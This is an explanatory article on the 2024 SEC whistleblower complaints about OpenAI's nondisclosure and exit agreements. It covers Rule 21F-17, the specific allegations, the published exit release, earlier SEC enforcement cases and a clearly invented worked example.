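# Whistleblower complaints to the SEC over OpenAI's employment agreements

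## What is the SEC's whistleblower program, and why did OpenAI insiders use it?

In June 2024 one or more insiders at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, filed a confidential complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the securities laws. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements unlawfully deterred people from reporting to regulators. On July 1 their lawyer sent a follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the lawyer wrote for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave the press a copy of the letter. The June complaint remains unpublished.

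OpenAI insiders took their complaints to the SEC, a financial regulator, even though the company has no shares on the stock market. They did so partly because of what the SEC regulates and partly because of its whistleblower program, which Congress created in 2010 to pay and protect people who bring the agency information.

### The SEC and private companies

The SEC, led by five commissioners, aims to protect investors, maintain fair and orderly markets and help businesses raise capital. Its enforcement staff investigate possible violations and bring civil cases, either in federal court or before the agency itself. The agency may seek fines, the return of illegal profits and bans from the securities industry, according to the SEC's *About the Division of Enforcement*.

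A security is, roughly, a financial instrument that people hold as an investment. Shares are the familiar example, but the legal definition is much wider. The list in the Securities Act of 1933, reproduced in Business Law Today, begins with "any note, stock, treasury stock." A security doesn't have to trade on a stock exchange. The SEC tells small-business founders that it regulates every offer and sale of securities, including a private company's sale to a single friend or relative. The company must either register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption.

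Private companies raise money through the exemptions. One of them, Rule 506(b), lets a company sell to investors if it doesn't advertise the offer. The main limit, according to the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024), is 35 non-accredited buyers in any 90 days. Accredited buyers are mostly wealthy people and institutions. Another exemption, Rule 701, covers securities that a private company issues to pay its staff. The SEC's *Final Rule* amending Rule 701 dates it to 1988. An eligible company may issue up to $1 million of securities this way, or more if formulas based on its size allow it. The SEC's *Employee Benefit Plans* (2024) states that a company issuing more than $10 million in twelve months must give the recipients financial information. An exemption spares the company from registering the sale, but the investor or employee still receives a security.

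### From a tip to an award

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. The act added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act, under which the SEC pays whistleblowers for information.

The process starts when an individual, or several people acting together, tells the SEC about a possible violation of the securities laws. To earn an award, the tip must contain "original information", meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. The person must also volunteer it before investigators ask about the same subject, and must file a form under penalty of perjury. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) warns that someone who has told a newspaper or another agency must still file with the SEC in time to qualify.

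SEC staff then sort the tips and send those that seem specific and credible enough to investigators in a regional office, a specialist unit or headquarters. If an investigation results in an action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award. The agency then decides whether the tip "led to" the result, for instance by causing staff to open the investigation or by contributing significantly to one already under way.

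A successful claimant gets between 10% and 30% of the money collected, and if a case has several claimants, their combined awards must fall within that range. If the SEC wins an order for $10 million but recovers only $4 million, the awards must total between $400,000 and $1.2 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved investigators much time and won an award, but received no payment with the final order because the agency had collected nothing. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by sanctions against violators.

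The largest award listed in *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, an SEC overview of the program, is $279 million, from May 2023. Most people who file get nothing. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 individuals and turned down 275. These figures do not give a success rate because an award usually comes years after the tip. For fiscal 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million.

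A tip about contracts alone can qualify. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm agreed in January 2024 to pay $18 million for violating the whistleblower protection rule, far above the $1 million threshold.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

Section 21F offers two levels of secrecy. Whistleblowers who give the SEC their names report confidentially, which means the agency may not release information that could reasonably be expected to identify them, even in response to a public-records request. But if the SEC brings a public case, it may have to give identifying material to the defendant. It may also share information with prosecutors and other regulators, subject to confidentiality conditions.

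A whistleblower can also remain anonymous to the SEC itself. An anonymous whistleblower who wants an award needs a lawyer to file the tip and certify that the client is real. The client signs the tip form under penalty of perjury and leaves it with the lawyer. When the SEC wrote these procedures in 2011, it also required the lawyer to agree to hand over the signed form within seven days if the agency suspected deliberate falsehoods. Whistleblowers must identify themselves to the SEC before they receive any payment.

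The statute also bars employers from firing, demoting or harassing a whistleblower for reporting to the SEC, though some employees don't meet the conditions for that protection.

### Rule 21F-17

A whistleblower award is of little use to someone whose employment contract forbids reporting to the SEC. The SEC addressed this in Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 with the rest of the program's rules. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Paragraph (a) forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person's direct contact with SEC staff about a possible breach of the securities laws. It gives one example, "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", and makes an exception for certain agreements covering information related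 to a lawyer's work for a client.

Congress encouraged insiders to come forward by offering them money, confidentiality and protection from retaliation. The SEC reasoned in 2011 that attempts to enforce a confidentiality agreement would undermine those incentives, and could keep people quiet even if the agreement was legally unenforceable.

The second sentence of that reasoning matters for OpenAI because an employee reading a severance agreement does not know which clauses a judge would strike out. If the wording frightens the employee into silence, the clause has had its effect even if no one ever tries to enforce it in court.

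Paragraph (b) of the rule lets SEC staff talk directly to an employee who has approached them, without asking the company's lawyers first. Legal ethics rules might otherwise require staff to ask, and the company would then learn who had been talking.

Rule 21F-17's prohibition is worded as "no person", so it covers more than employers, and the SEC has used it against people who tried to silence investors and customers. Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, so an employee who thinks a contract breaks it can send the agency a tip but cannot sue under it.

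### The contract terms in dispute

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to share a company's confidential information. Companies have ordinary reasons to use one, mainly to protect trade secrets. An NDA becomes a problem when it defines "confidential" so broadly that it covers evidence of wrongdoing and makes no exception for disclosures to regulators.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company. It is broader than an NDA in one respect, because criticism can breach it without revealing a secret. A former employee who repeats a damaging fact already reported in a newspaper may breach the clause.

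A prior-consent clause requires anyone bound by it to get the company's permission before sharing confidential information with others, including the government. This comes close to banning whistleblowing, because whistleblowers must identify themselves to their employer to ask permission. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) cites past cases against companies that required employees to give notice or get approval before speaking to the agency.

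An award waiver leaves employees free to report but requires them to give up any money a government agency might pay for the tip. This removes the incentive at the centre of Section 21F, and SEC staff say such limits may also violate the rule.

To avoid these problems, companies use a carve-out, a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement restricts reports to government agencies. SEC staff warn that a company that includes a carve-out can still break the rule if another clause or a separate company policy restricts those reports.

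### OpenAI in mid-2024

In mid-2024, OpenAI was a private company controlled by a nonprofit. It had raised billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors, and it paid employees partly in equity. In May, the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause or risk losing equity they had already earned. After fierce criticism, OpenAI told former employees within a week that it would not enforce those clauses. It did this before the June complaint reached the SEC.

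Employees who worried about the safety of OpenAI's models had no obvious regulator to call, because the United States had no general law on AI safety and no federal agency assigned to receive reports about it. But the SEC had an office for whistleblowers, a procedure for anonymous tips and a rule directed at the kind of contract the insiders were complaining about. It would have been little help with a tip solely about a dangerous model, because the SEC says it cannot act on matters outside the securities laws, although it may refer them elsewhere.

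A complaint about the contracts avoided that obstacle. Under Rule 21F-17, an attempt to impede a report can be a violation even if it fails, so the whistleblowers did not need to show that the agreements had stopped anyone. The SEC invites people who have signed a restrictive agreement to send in a copy as a tip. However, the insiders had to accept a narrower inquiry, because the SEC could examine whether OpenAI's agreements kept people from talking to SEC staff but had no mandate to judge whether the company was building AI safely.

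The main events of those months were as follows. The September cases come from the SEC's list of actions over attempts to impede reporting, and none of them is against OpenAI.

- May 17, 2024: Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements.
- May 23: OpenAI tells former employees that it will not enforce their non-disparagement clauses.
- June 4: Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks.
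- June: The whistleblowers file the June complaint with the SEC.
- July 1: Their lawyer sends the July 1 letter to Gensler.
- July 13: The Washington Post breaks the news of the letter.
- July 22: Five senators write to OpenAI about safety and its treatment of employees.
- July 31: OpenAI replies to the senators.
- August 1: Grassley writes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the agreements.
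- August 8: Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan send Altman questions of their own.
- September 4: The SEC charges the broker Nationwide Planning and two affiliated advisers under Rule 21F-17.
- September 9: The SEC charges seven public companies under the same rule.
- September 26: The SEC charges GQG Partners, an investment adviser, under it too.

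## What did the 2024 submissions allege and ask for?

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer at the Washington firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, filed both submissions. The June complaint included copies of OpenAI's agreements as exhibits, but neither the complaint nor the exhibits have been published. In the seven-page July 1 letter, Kohn urged Gensler and the other commissioners to open an investigation based on that complaint. Almost everything outsiders know about the allegations comes from the letter and Kohn's remarks to the press.

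The complaint appears to have covered more than the letter, in which Kohn concentrated on the contracts. Kohn wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the complaint sought an investigation of both the agreements and "the underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from disclosing." He did not describe the misconduct or say whether his clients had evidence of any.

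According to ABC News, the whistleblowers themselves gave the letter to Grassley's office. The Washington Post based *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) on the office's copy. The headline of the law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), is misleading because only the letter became public, not the complaint. In the same release, the firm insists that the details of the complaint must stay confidential.

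Kohn's firm is an advocate for its clients, who could receive an award. It calls the contracts illegal throughout, although no court or regulator had ruled on them. The firm also knows the field well, and Kohn says it has opposed restrictive NDAs since 1988 and filed the first successful SEC case against one in 2015.

### The four alleged violations

Kohn alleged four violations, each in a line or two. His footnotes cite earlier SEC orders against other companies and do not quote OpenAI's contracts, so readers can tell what kind of clause he objected to but not how OpenAI worded it. He did not allege in any of the four that OpenAI stopped a particular person from reporting.

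He began with the non-disparagement clauses, which he said had no exemption for telling the SEC about securities violations. It is hard to report a violation without criticizing the company. If a clause bans disparaging statements to any third party, an employee who reads it literally may conclude that it covers statements to the SEC.

Kohn also alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. If the contracts did require this, it is the most serious of the four allegations, because OpenAI could have refused consent. The SEC's first case under Rule 21F-17, against the contractor KBR in 2015, concerned a similar requirement.

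The next item is "Confidentiality requirements with respect to agreements, that themselves contain securities violations." Kohn appears to mean that OpenAI made people keep their contracts secret even when the contracts broke securities law. In a Rule 21F-17 case the contract is the main evidence, and an employee who obeys the secrecy clause cannot show the contract to the SEC. Kohn compared this requirement to an agreement in which J.P. Morgan's clients promised not to reveal even that the agreement existed.

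A careful person may take such a clause very literally, as one former OpenAI employee did. This person described the experience in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post that tried to work out which former staff were still bound by exit agreements. OpenAI had emailed them a release from the non-disparagement clause. They wanted to say so publicly, but noticed that they still had a duty not to acknowledge the agreement, and said nothing until the human resources department gave permission. The account concerns public speech, not reporting to the SEC, but someone this cautious about announcing a release would probably also hesitate to send the contract to a regulator.

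Kohn's last allegation was that OpenAI used award waivers, which made employees give up compensation that Congress had created to encourage reporting.

Kohn also told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. According to him, OpenAI told staff to keep company information confidential or face "severe sanctions", without recognising their right to give it to the government. The firm's fact sheet on the case cites the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). That law, passed in 2016, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It also requires employers to mention this protection in their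 confidentiality agreements. An employer that omits the notice cannot collect certain damages and legal fees if it sues the employee under the act, but the omission is not itself a securities violation. A missing notice would therefore help Kohn mainly as evidence that employees would have found the contracts threatening.

Aaron Nicodemus, editor-in-chief of the trade publication Compliance Week, reported another allegation, that employees had to notify OpenAI of their communications with government regulators. Kohn's list of four violations does not include this allegation, though one of OpenAI's published contracts contains a narrower notification requirement.

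### The arguments for an investigation

Kohn relied heavily on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 30, 2023 order on the development and use of AI. He wrote that the order "requires nothing less" than swift enforcement of Rule 21F-17 in the AI sector because it made every federal agency responsible for reducing AI's risks.

The order gives Kohn little support. The passage he relied on for the SEC's duty to act is a promise to "enforce existing consumer protection laws and principles" and to add safeguards against fraud, bias and similar harms. It does not mention investors or whistleblowers. The order's definition of "agency" also excluded independent regulators such as the SEC. In any case, the SEC had written Rule 21F-17 twelve years earlier, and a president's statement of AI policy could not change what the rule forbids. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025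 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), which removed one of Kohn's reasons for urgency but did not affect his legal claim.

He also argued that restrictive NDAs are "particularly egregious" when the technology might endanger humanity. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) notes that he cited a 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction" from AI, which Altman had signed. That could be a reason for the SEC to prioritize this case, but it doesn't affect whether a clause violates the rule, which covers only impeding reports about securities violations.

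Kohn's second legal argument involved criminal law. He asked the SEC to make sure nobody had violated 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which Congress added in the Sarbanes-Oxley corporate reforms of 2002. Section 1513, titled *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, begins with the murder of witnesses. Subsection (e) makes it a crime to retaliate by deliberately harming someone, including by interfering with their job or livelihood, because that person gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years.

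The criminal retaliation statute fits the contracts badly because it requires both an earlier report and a harmful act in response. If a clause succeeds in keeping an employee quiet, there is no report to retaliate against. The statute might apply if OpenAI had cancelled someone's equity because that person had gone to the FBI, but Kohn did not publicly identify any such case, and his press statement said only that the agreements "potentially" violated obstruction laws. The SEC has only civil powers, so it would have had to refer the matter to prosecutors.

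Kohn's argument that reform does not excuse earlier contracts was stronger. By July 1 OpenAI had already begun to change its exit terms, which he acknowledged by referring to "prior NDAs" and to reforms "apparently being undertaken". Law360 could not establish whether the agreements he described were still in force. Kohn cited the KBR case, in which the SEC sanctioned the company even though it had written its confidentiality statement before the Dodd-Frank Act existed and had agreed to correct the wording. KBR also agreed to contact people who had signed the statement since August 2011, after the SEC adopted the rule, so the SEC was not applying the rule retroactively.

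A practical reason for treating old contracts this way is that when a company rewrites its standard form, people who signed the previous one may go on obeying it unless the company tells them otherwise. Legal Dive, a news site for corporate lawyers, interpreted Kohn's request similarly. Even if OpenAI's newest agreements complied with the law, the remedy would be to contact the people who had signed the old ones and make up for any harm, such as withheld severance pay.

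OpenAI wrote to former employees in May, but the emails they quoted in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* differ. In one, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. In another, it released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, which would leave any secrecy clause, prior-consent clause or award waiver in place. None of the quoted passages mentions a right to contact the SEC. Kohn's argument still needs two qualifications. KBR settled with the SEC, so no court tested the agency's reasoning, and a company's reforms can still persuade the agency to ask for a smaller penalty.

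### What Kohn asked the SEC to do

In the letter Kohn requested four measures. He wanted the SEC to:

- make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance, investor or other agreement that contains a nondisclosure clause;
- make OpenAI notify all current and former employees of its violations and of their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously;
- fine OpenAI for each improper agreement;
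- direct OpenAI to cure the "chilling effect" of its past practices, or, in the words of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, to correct its "culture of secrecy".

The request for documents goes well beyond employment contracts because investors also sign NDAs, and the rule covers those too. Handing over the agreements would also reveal their full contents, which outsiders know only in part.

Of the four measures, notification would probably achieve the most for the least money, because a plain letter can correct employees' mistaken beliefs about what they have promised. Kohn had a precedent for this, since KBR had agreed to send employees a copy of the SEC's order.

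The fines could have been large, depending on how the SEC counted violations. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 former employees may have signed exit agreements. This rough figure comes from an incomplete list of former employees and excludes the contracts that current employees signed when they joined.

The request to correct a culture of secrecy is the vaguest. The SEC can order a company to stop violating a rule and can require notices and new wording, but it is much less clear how the agency would decide that a culture had changed.

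Kohn wrote that enforcement was meant "not as an attack on OpenAI" but as a message to other AI companies and the wider technology industry. His firm also published a longer set of demands aimed at companies in general, which Whistleblower Network News summarised. These included significant fines even for companies that have fixed their agreements, and awards for whistleblowers who report illegal NDAs, which would have benefited the firm's own clients among others.

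### OpenAI's reply

In the first report by The Washington Post, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said, "Our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures." She added that OpenAI considered rigorous debate about AI essential and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

She did not deny that the earlier contracts contained the terms Kohn had described. The change she mentioned dealt with non-disparagement, and her statement did not address prior consent, secrecy or award waivers. A whistleblower policy does not necessarily solve the problem, because a company can have a generous policy and a restrictive contract at the same time. An employee who notices the conflict has good reason to worry more about the contract, which they signed and which may have money attached to it.

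### What the published exit agreement shows

Some of this can be checked against the exit papers that former employees gave Vox in May 2024. Vox published several versions, including a 2024 contract called a General Release and its covering letter. In the contract, OpenAI (2024) offered departing employees only one thing for signing, the right to keep vested equity they had already earned. The covering letter gave them 60 days to sign, but the release itself became void after seven days.

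The release contained a fairly broad carve-out for reports to the government. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the release stops an employee from filing charges with, giving information to or assisting an investigation by "any state or federal agency". Paragraph 20, on arbitration, repeats that employees may communicate with government agencies. Paragraph 5 names the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Labor Relations Board, which handle workplace disputes, as examples. The SEC is not named, but "any" is wide enough to include it.

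This weakens two of Kohn's allegations, at least for this contract. The non-disparagement clause, in paragraph 14, has its own exception for "protected rights" that employees cannot sign away. A securities lawyer would say that reporting to the SEC is one of those rights, but a departing engineer might not know that, because the clause's only example comes from labour law. Kohn was right that the contract had no exemption specifically for the SEC, but it did have some exemption for reports to the government.

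The prior-consent clause, in paragraph 12, bars former employees from disclosing "proprietary information" without written permission from OpenAI's chief operating officer. The definition is broad enough to include staffing, practices and contract provisions. Paragraph 12 makes no exception for disclosures to the government. An employee would have to infer one from a sentence in paragraph 5, which appears in a passage about lawsuits. If an employee breached the agreement, OpenAI could seek damages and legal fees and take back the equity under paragraph 11.

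The carve-out has a larger gap. New OpenAI employees signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined, and under paragraph 12 the exit release leaves that agreement "unaffected". Paragraph 19 has similar wording. So if the joining agreement had no exception for reports to regulators, the exception in the exit release would not supply one. The release refers to the joining agreement as Exhibit A, but the published file does not include it.

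That missing document may matter more than the one Vox published, because confidentiality terms bind every employee who joins, while only those who leave see an exit release. One former employee, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, considered confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to criticising AI companies, since they cover anything a person has observed at work. They had signed the release but could not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting a decision.

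Paragraph 10 directly supports Kohn's complaint about secrecy. Employees had to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever", and could show them only to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family. The paragraph makes exceptions for disclosures required by law and, again, for "protected rights", but it does not state that an employee may send the contract to the SEC.

The award waiver is harder to judge. In paragraph 5, employees give up "any monetary or other recovery" if a government agency or anyone else pursues claims on their behalf. In paragraph 20, they give up further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. Neither passage clearly covers an SEC award, because the SEC does not sue on the whistleblower's behalf and pays awards from its own fund, not with money from OpenAI. But few people leaving a job know how the SEC finances its awards.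 Someone who reads that they may talk to the government but must give up any money could easily think that this includes a whistleblower award, and OpenAI put nothing in the release to correct that impression. Paragraph 6 may reinforce it, because it lists "whistleblowing" among the past legal claims against the company that the employee gives up.

The notification duty that Nicodemus reported may come from paragraph 14, which requires an employee who receives an order from a court or government agency to promptly tell OpenAI's human resources department. This is narrower than a duty to report every contact with a regulator, and it would not apply to someone who volunteers a tip. It could still expose a person who receives a formal demand for testimony or documents. The release contains only civil penalties, not the threat of criminal prosecution that Kohn alleged. If that threat existed,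 it was in another document, probably the joining agreement.

OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, an undated contract for job applicants, also permits complaints to government agencies. It shows that the company's lawyers knew how to write such an exception, but it doesn't show what employees signed in 2024.

The published release therefore supports a milder case than the one Kohn put to the SEC. Its general carve-out was some distance from the clauses that most needed it, and a reader could easily misunderstand its waiver of money. Whether his stronger claims are true depends on the agreements attached to the June complaint. The public does not know which agreements those were, or whether they included this release.

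The same secrecy makes it hard to know whether OpenAI was the only AI developer to face such a complaint. An SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, so the public would normally learn of a similar filing about another company only if someone involved revealed it.

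## How does Rule 21F-17 decide whether a contract is unlawful?

To apply Rule 21F-17(a) to a contract, the SEC has to identify a person who took some action and an individual whom that action would impede from talking to SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule does not mention the company's intentions or require that anyone actually kept quiet. Most of the legal dispute about the rule concerns how much the SEC can infer from those omissions.

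### The elements of the rule

The prohibition applies to companies as well as people, since both count as a "person" in law. It protects any "individual", whether or not they work for the person or company that impedes their communication with the SEC.

Rule 21F-17 covers only direct communication with SEC staff. A contract that stops an engineer from talking to a newspaper or a safety researcher does not break the rule if she can still talk to the SEC. Many confidentiality clauses prevent this because they forbid disclosure to "any third party", which includes the SEC.

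The rule covers communications with the SEC about a "possible" securities law violation, so the employee does not have to prove that one occurred. A clause can break the rule without mentioning securities, because a ban on sharing financial records also stops an employee from sending the SEC evidence of fraud. The SEC's order *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022) states that the company's definition of confidential information included prices, business plans and financial reports, and that whistleblower complaints often contain this kind of material.

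Nearly all the difficulty in applying the rule comes from the remaining phrase, "any action to impede". Suing or threatening to sue an employee for talking to the SEC is plainly such an action. It is less obvious that a company takes such an action by putting a sentence in a standard contract and doing nothing more.

### A breach on the wording alone

The SEC decided in the KBR case that an agreement's wording alone can violate Rule 21F-17. KBR investigated employees' complaints internally, including complaints about possible securities violations. Its investigators had witnesses sign a statement agreeing not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". Witnesses who broke that agreement could lose their jobs.

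The SEC acknowledged in its order *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) that it knew of no employee whom the statement had kept from contacting the agency, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. It still found a violation because the language itself impeded such contact. KBR paid $130,000 and added a sentence telling employees that they could report to any government agency without getting the company's permission or notifying it. In the SEC's press release on the case, *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the head of the whistleblower office told other employers to amend agreements that "in word or effect" stop employees from reporting.

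The corporate law firm WilmerHale argued in *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* that the SEC had gone beyond its own rule. It said an "action to impede" means an action taken for the purpose of impeding, and the SEC had not found that KBR had that purpose. It also noted that the rule's examples are enforcing and threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, which suggests that merely having one is lawful. It added that KBR's statement was a common precaution to protect legal privilege and keep witnesses from influencing each other, and that no evidence showed any employee had read it as a ban on going to the government.

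The argument about examples is weaker, because the rule forbids "any action" and introduces enforcement with the word "including", so enforcement is only one example of what it forbids. The argument about purpose is better, because the wording can be read either way. The SEC's practical answer is that an employee who reads a clause, believes it and stays silent leaves no evidence, so if the agency had to produce such a person, it could act only against clauses that had failed to silence someone.

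A company today also has a weaker claim to innocence than KBR did, because KBR's form was older than the rule. A company that wrote a similar clause in 2023 had eight years of published orders to consult, so it is fair to ask what the clause was for.

### Clauses that require consent

Brink's, which transports cash for banks and shops, lost that excuse. From at least 2015, its new American employees had to sign an agreement not to give confidential information to any third party without an executive officer's written authorization. Two days after the KBR order, an outside lawyer sent the company's legal departments a memo about the order and recommended adding a carve-out. A week later, the legal team in Texas changed the standard contract but left out the carve-out and added a $75,000 penalty, plus the company's legal fees, for anyone who broke the agreement.

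Brink's used that version for four years, while hiring 2,000 to 3,000 people a year. In January 2017, its lawyers in Virginia added an exemption for whistleblowers to managers' severance contracts and sent the wording to the team in Texas, which did not change the contracts for new staff. Brink's corrected the new-staff contracts in April 2019, more than a year after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It paid $400,000.

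The SEC reasoned that Brink's had forced employees to choose between asking for permission, which would identify them to the company as whistleblowers, and reporting without it, which would risk the $75,000. The same reasoning would apply to a contract that puts an employee's shares at risk, and an OpenAI employee's shares could be worth much more than that.

BlueLinx, an Atlanta distributor of building products, used milder terms in its severance agreements. Some required departing employees to get the company's written consent before disclosing confidential information. Others allowed disclosure only if the law required it and the employee first notified the company. The SEC's order *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016) treats notice much like consent, because either one identifies the whistleblower to the company.

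BlueLinx's agreement is also the closest in structure to the OpenAI release that Vox published. In 2013 BlueLinx added a sentence saying that nothing in the agreement prevented the employee from filing a charge with the SEC. But the confidentiality clause still required notice before disclosure, with no exception for the SEC, and the SEC counted this as a violation. OpenAI's release also permitted contact with agencies in one paragraph and required consent for disclosures in another. However, its permission covered giving information to an agency as well as filing a charge, so OpenAI would have a better defence than BlueLinx had.

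### Clauses that take away the award

BlueLinx's new sentence said that employees could file a charge but gave up "the right to any monetary recovery" connected with it. About 160 people signed agreements with this wording. The SEC found that the waiver removed "critically important financial incentives" for reporting, and BlueLinx paid a total of $265,000 for the two kinds of clause.

A week later the SEC settled with Health Net, a California health insurer. In August 2011, just as Rule 21F-17 took effect, Health Net had revised its severance agreement to require departing employees to waive the right to apply for an award under Section 21F, which the contract cited by number. About 600 people signed the agreement.

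In June 2013 Health Net removed the reference to Section 21F from its release and added a promise that closely followed the rule's wording. It said that nothing in the release should be read "to impede the employee from communicating directly with" a government regulator. But employees still had to waive any individual monetary recovery in proceedings based on what they told an agency, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The SEC's order *In the Matter of Health Net, Inc* (2016) found that both versions violated the rule. As with KBR, the agency knew of nobody who had stayed silent and no attempt to enforce the waiver. Health Net paid $340,000 and agreed to try to contact the former employees who had signed.

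The reasoning about award waivers differs from the reasoning about consent, because an employee who has signed a waiver can still tell the SEC everything. To call the waiver an impediment, the SEC has to rely on the purpose of the statute. It quoted a Senate committee's view that the minimum payout was a critical part of the program because people take an "enormous risk" when they report. That is a sensible account of how people behave, but it is harder to say whether removing a reward means the same thing as putting up an obstacle.

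Employers often have an innocent explanation for these waivers. *SEC Increases Scrutiny of Whistleblower Protections* (Axelrod, Fryman and colleagues, 2023) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lets departing employees give up money from discrimination claims while keeping the right to file them. A lawyer who drafts severance agreements may use that wording without thinking about the SEC. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, still paid a penalty in 2023 over such a waiver.

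### Clauses that keep a settlement secret

According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm regularly asked retail clients to sign a restrictive confidential release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. It did this with hundreds of clients from March 2020 to July 2023.

A client who signed the release could not disclose the allegations, the facts or anything else about the account, "including but not limited to, the existence or terms of this Agreement". It did allow clients and their lawyers to respond to an inquiry from the SEC or another regulator, and to make disclosures that the law required.

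The SEC found this exception for answering its questions inadequate because the clients still could not approach the agency on their own initiative. Someone has to tell the SEC that there is something to inquire about, and the exception does not cover that person. An exception for disclosures "required by law" has the same defect, since the law does not require anyone to send in a tip. OpenAI's published release contained that exception in its secrecy paragraph, next to a vaguer one for "protected rights" that might have covered someone who reported voluntarily.

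The $18 million penalty is far above those in the other cases, which ranged from $130,000 to $400,000, so it is a poor guide to what an employer would pay for a bad severance agreement. The $35 million that the video game company Activision Blizzard paid in 2023 is a poor guide too. Davis Polk's *SEC files two more actions alleging employee severance agreements violated whistleblower protections* (2023) explains that severance terms were only part of that case.

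### A worked example

The following contract, company and employee are invented. Fernhill Robotics is dismissing Dana, an accountant, who suspects that it showed investors sales that never took place. It offers her this:

> In exchange for eight weeks' pay, Employee will not disclose Confidential Information to any third party without the Company's written consent. "Confidential Information" means all non-public information about the Company's business, finances and products. If Employee breaches this paragraph, Employee will repay the severance.

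Fernhill counts as a "person" under the rule, and Dana is an individual. Her suspicion concerns a possible securities violation, because lying to investors about sales can be securities fraud. The sales records are non-public financial information and the SEC is a third party, so the contract, read literally, requires her to get Fernhill's consent before sending them to the agency. Asking for consent would reveal to the company who is reporting it, but she may owe it eight weeks' pay if she sends the records without asking.

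Under the reasoning in KBR and Brink's, Fernhill broke the rule when it had Dana sign, even though she never contacts the SEC and Fernhill would never have asked for the money back. The same would be true for a warehouse colleague who signed the same form and suspected nothing, because the SEC judges the wording, not the signer's state of mind.

Now suppose Fernhill's lawyer adds a general carve-out:

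> Nothing in this Agreement prevents Employee from reporting possible violations of law to any government agency.

This probably fixes the problem. The sentence covers the whole agreement, including the confidentiality paragraph, and it lets Dana contact the SEC without waiting for the SEC to contact her. A cautious lawyer would add more detail from the carve-outs that BlueLinx and Brink's accepted in their settlements. Both say that the employee may hand over documents and need not notify the company, and the Brink's version adds that she will not face financial penalties for doing so. Without those details, Dana might wonder whether "reporting" includes taking the sales records with her.

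Fernhill then adds one more sentence:

> Employee waives any right to money from any proceeding that results from such a report.

The contract now breaks the rule again because Dana waives the award Congress offered her for reporting. The carve-out doesn't fix this, since it only gives her permission to report. If her tip led to a case in which the SEC collected $5 million, she would be entitled to between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and she has given that up for eight weeks' pay. Health Net's 2013 agreement had the same combination, with a carve-out that even used the word "impede".

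Fernhill could fix the contract without giving up what it legitimately wants by limiting the waiver to money from Dana's own employment claims and stating that she may accept a government award for information.

A carve-out can fail in other ways too. To receive severance, departing employees of the property firm CBRE had to state that they had not filed a complaint against it with any government agency. In 2015 CBRE added a sentence allowing them to file one in future. An employee who had already gone to the SEC would still have had to lie or give up the severance. Davis Polk report that the SEC found the added sentence insufficient because it covered only future complaints, and CBRE paid $375,000.

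### How far can "impede" stretch?

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce was the most persistent critic within the agency of broad readings of Rule 21F-17. She made her main objection in a case that did not involve contracts.

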